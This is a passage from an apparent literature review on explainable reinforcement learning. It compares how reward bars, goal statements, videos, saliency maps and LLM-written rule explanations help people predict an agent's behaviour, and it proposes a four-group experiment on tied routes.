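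Reward bars significantly improved these judgements, with p-values between .014 and .018 on the highway and below .001 in Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars (p = .002). Septon and colleagues don't give standardised effect sizes, but they do report accuracy for one of the harder questions, whether the highway agent just described cared more about speed or about changing lanes:

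| Scenes | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 18% | 44% |
| Chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33% accuracy. The bars raised accuracy from below chance to about half, which is a large improvement, though many people still answered incorrectly.

The test suited reward bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their agents used HRA, whose component values needn't match the agent's policy. In HRA, multiplying one kind of reward by 8 multiplies its component value by 8, whatever the agent does. The bars can therefore reveal the designer's weights even when they poorly predict the rewards the agent will receive. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also decided the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars were based on.

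Participants identified the agent's priorities but did not predict its actions. Someone who knows that speed is a car's top priority still can't tell which of two equally fast lanes it will choose.

### Working out a goal from an explanation

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people what a Ms. Pac-Man agent was trying to do. They trained a separate agent for each of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each of four types of explanation, for a total of 400 answers per type. The last two columns of the table combine the answers "confident" and "very confident".

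| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

With four goals to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. People shown the forecast from temporal reward decomposition recognised the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time but averaged only about 30% on the other three. Most of the forecast's advantage over guessing therefore came from one goal, which people could identify from a minus sign alone because only the agent trying to lose a life received negative rewards.

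The videos were the only explanation that helped people beat guessing for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. They were also the only explanation with which more confident people were generally more accurate. People who were "very confident" when given the description of the next action were right only 20.8% of the time. Septon and colleagues similarly found that reward bars made people more accurate but no more satisfied than the policy summaries did.

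Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, and suggest that a group given only a plain description of the next action can sometimes take its place. If that description counts as no explanation, the saliency maps did worse than no explanation. Towers and colleagues suspect that people and neural networks attend to different features when they pursue the same goal.

The study didn't include reward bars, and adding them would have been difficult because a large bar labelled "dots" would almost give the answer away. Gyevnar and Towers warn that any goal test becomes pointless if the explanation contains the goal.

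### From a stated goal to the next moves

The display proposed by Rietz and colleagues already shows the agent's goal, so the observer has to use the goal to predict what the agent will do, rather than infer the goal from an explanation.

These tasks can differ in difficulty even for a perfect reasoner. On the open grid with 20 equally good paths, a first step east reveals the target with certainty. But someone who knows the agent is going to the right-hand target first and considers all paths equally likely can predict that step with only 60% confidence.

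In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave 15 people either a goal or a table of rewards for a simulated robot or car, and asked which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. Participants chose correctly in 42 of 45 cases with goals (93.3%) and 41 of 45 with rewards (91.1%). Most found goals easier to use, but the difference in accuracy was far too small to be significant.

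This is encouraging for displays that name a goal, but each question had only one correct video. Rani and colleagues define an objective as *underspecified* if it allows optimal behaviour other than the behaviour its author wanted, which is what happens when there are ties. They also define prediction as judging whether some optimal solution would produce a given behaviour. In the corridor, videos of the robot turning north and turning south would both pass this test, but an observer in the northern arm needs to know which way it will turn.

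### When two strategies share the same next step

The closest existing test of that question uses explanations in ordinary language. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate an agent. For any state, they extract the rules that lead to the chosen action and prompt a language model to turn them into an explanation.

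Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated rescue workers in a grid of 20 rooms. Some agents explore every room before clearing any rubble, while others clear rubble as soon as they find it. They call a state *ambiguous* when both strategies lead to the same action now but to different actions on the next step. The robot's step toward the junction is ambiguous in the same way, except that the robot's policies are equally good for one reward, while the rescue agents follow different strategies.

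Without the rules, GPT-4 tended to predict that an agent would clear rubble. In 20 ambiguous states where the agent was exploring, it never identified the strategy, even when given examples of the agent's past actions. With the rules, it identified the strategy in 18 states and also predicted the next action in 18. It named the exact room the agent was heading for in only 7, so it often predicted the next action without identifying the destination.

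The explanations were less useful when a rubble-clearing agent was about to complete its current goal. GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action in only 8 of 20 such states, because the rules mostly concerned that goal. A display that names only the current goal has the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 people, mostly to see whether the explanations helped them predict the agent's next action. Participants watched part of a run and made a prediction, then read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with the rule-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on past moves, or the bare rules in template sentences. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher, depending on the comparison. The paper's main text and appendix assign these figures to different comparisons, so only the range is safe to quote.

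Here too, participants didn't significantly prefer the explanations that helped them most. The rule-based explanations helped them predict much better than the ones based on past moves, but they had no significant preference for them. In interviews, some said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because the explanations could be valid for another strategy. This is a serious problem when several policies are optimal, because an explanation written for a robot that turns south would sound reasonable to someone watching a robot that is about to turn north.

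### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether component values and a stated goal together help people predict what an agent will do. In *Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning For A Cooperative Sorting Task*, Madsen and Adamik (2021) showed people different types of explanation from a hierarchical robot, but assessed the participants on how they sorted waste with it. Fernandes and Sardinha announced their cooking agent's subtasks and measured the team's score. Neither outcome shows whether people knew what the agent would do next.

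The experiment needs four groups: one shown no explanation, one shown reward bars, one shown the goal, and one shown both. All groups should watch the same agent, so that differences in behaviour can't affect the comparison. The task should be small enough for researchers to calculate the component values exactly. In both groups that see the bars, the bars should cover the whole remaining trip, unlike the hierarchical agent's bars in the navigation study.

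The agent should choose between tied options at random before each trip and store its choice, so that the bars and the goal describe the trip it is about to make. If it always turned north, participants could learn this from experience and ignore the explanation.

The states should include several kinds of tie, each between two routes with the same total value. The table shows the best accuracy that a perfect reasoner could achieve in predicting the agent's route if they knew the map, the rewards, and that the agent is optimal.

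| Routes available | No explanation | Bars | Goal | Goal and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best route | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Routes to different targets, with different component values | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Routes to different targets, with the same component values | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Routes to the same target, with different component values | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
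| Routes to the same target, with the same component values | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fourth row matters most for the proposal by Rietz and colleagues, because it is the only one in which bars can improve on the goal alone. For example, the delivery vehicle's near road and left-hand far road both end at the same depot, but only one has an obstacle penalty. In the last row, no explanation can help, so any group that scores well above 50% must be getting information from somewhere else.

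Real people may score well below these figures. In the tank study, the group with the most information made the worst predictions at three decisions, so people who see both the goal and the bars could do worse than those who see only the goal.

Participants should see the explanation before they predict, unlike in the tank study. But in the next-action test, they could then find the answer by adding up the bars for each action, because the agent takes the action with the highest total. Researchers could avoid this problem by telling every group the next action and asking only about later ones. The questions should come a few steps before the routes separate, and ask where the agent will be after, say, 3, 5 and 10 steps. Participants may need to know only the agent's current goal to answer correctly about the third step, but the agent may have already reached that goal by the tenth.

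Predictions about a hierarchical agent's sub-goals are also easy to score, because the agent records each goal its higher level selects. Researchers could show participants the current goal, ask them to predict the next one, and check their answers against the record.

Participants should give a probability for each route instead of picking one. Someone who correctly believes two routes are equally likely will pick the right one half the time, and so will someone who is always certain but right only half the time. Their probabilities would distinguish them, which matters because people in the Ms. Pac-Man study were often confident and wrong.

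Two further tests would show whether the bars help people understand the agent's reasons as well as its route. The first follows Gyevnar and Towers, who suggest asking what change to the situation would make the agent act differently. In the arena, participants could say whether the agent would still step south if the obstacle were gone. In the second test, participants could decide whether to stop the agent during each of several runs, some normal and some with a deliberate fault. Rietz and colleagues were concerned with this decision. People who see only the goal might stop the agent when it is taking a sensible detour.

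A fifth group could watch a recording of the agent in a similar situation, since videos did best in the Ms. Pac-Man study. But if two routes are tied, the recording might show the agent taking the other one.

The number of participants a study needs depends mainly on how much the bars improve people's predictions beyond knowing the goal. If each person answers one question, a study would need about 58 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 250 per group for a rise from 75% to 85%. The tank study had about 31 per group. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar.
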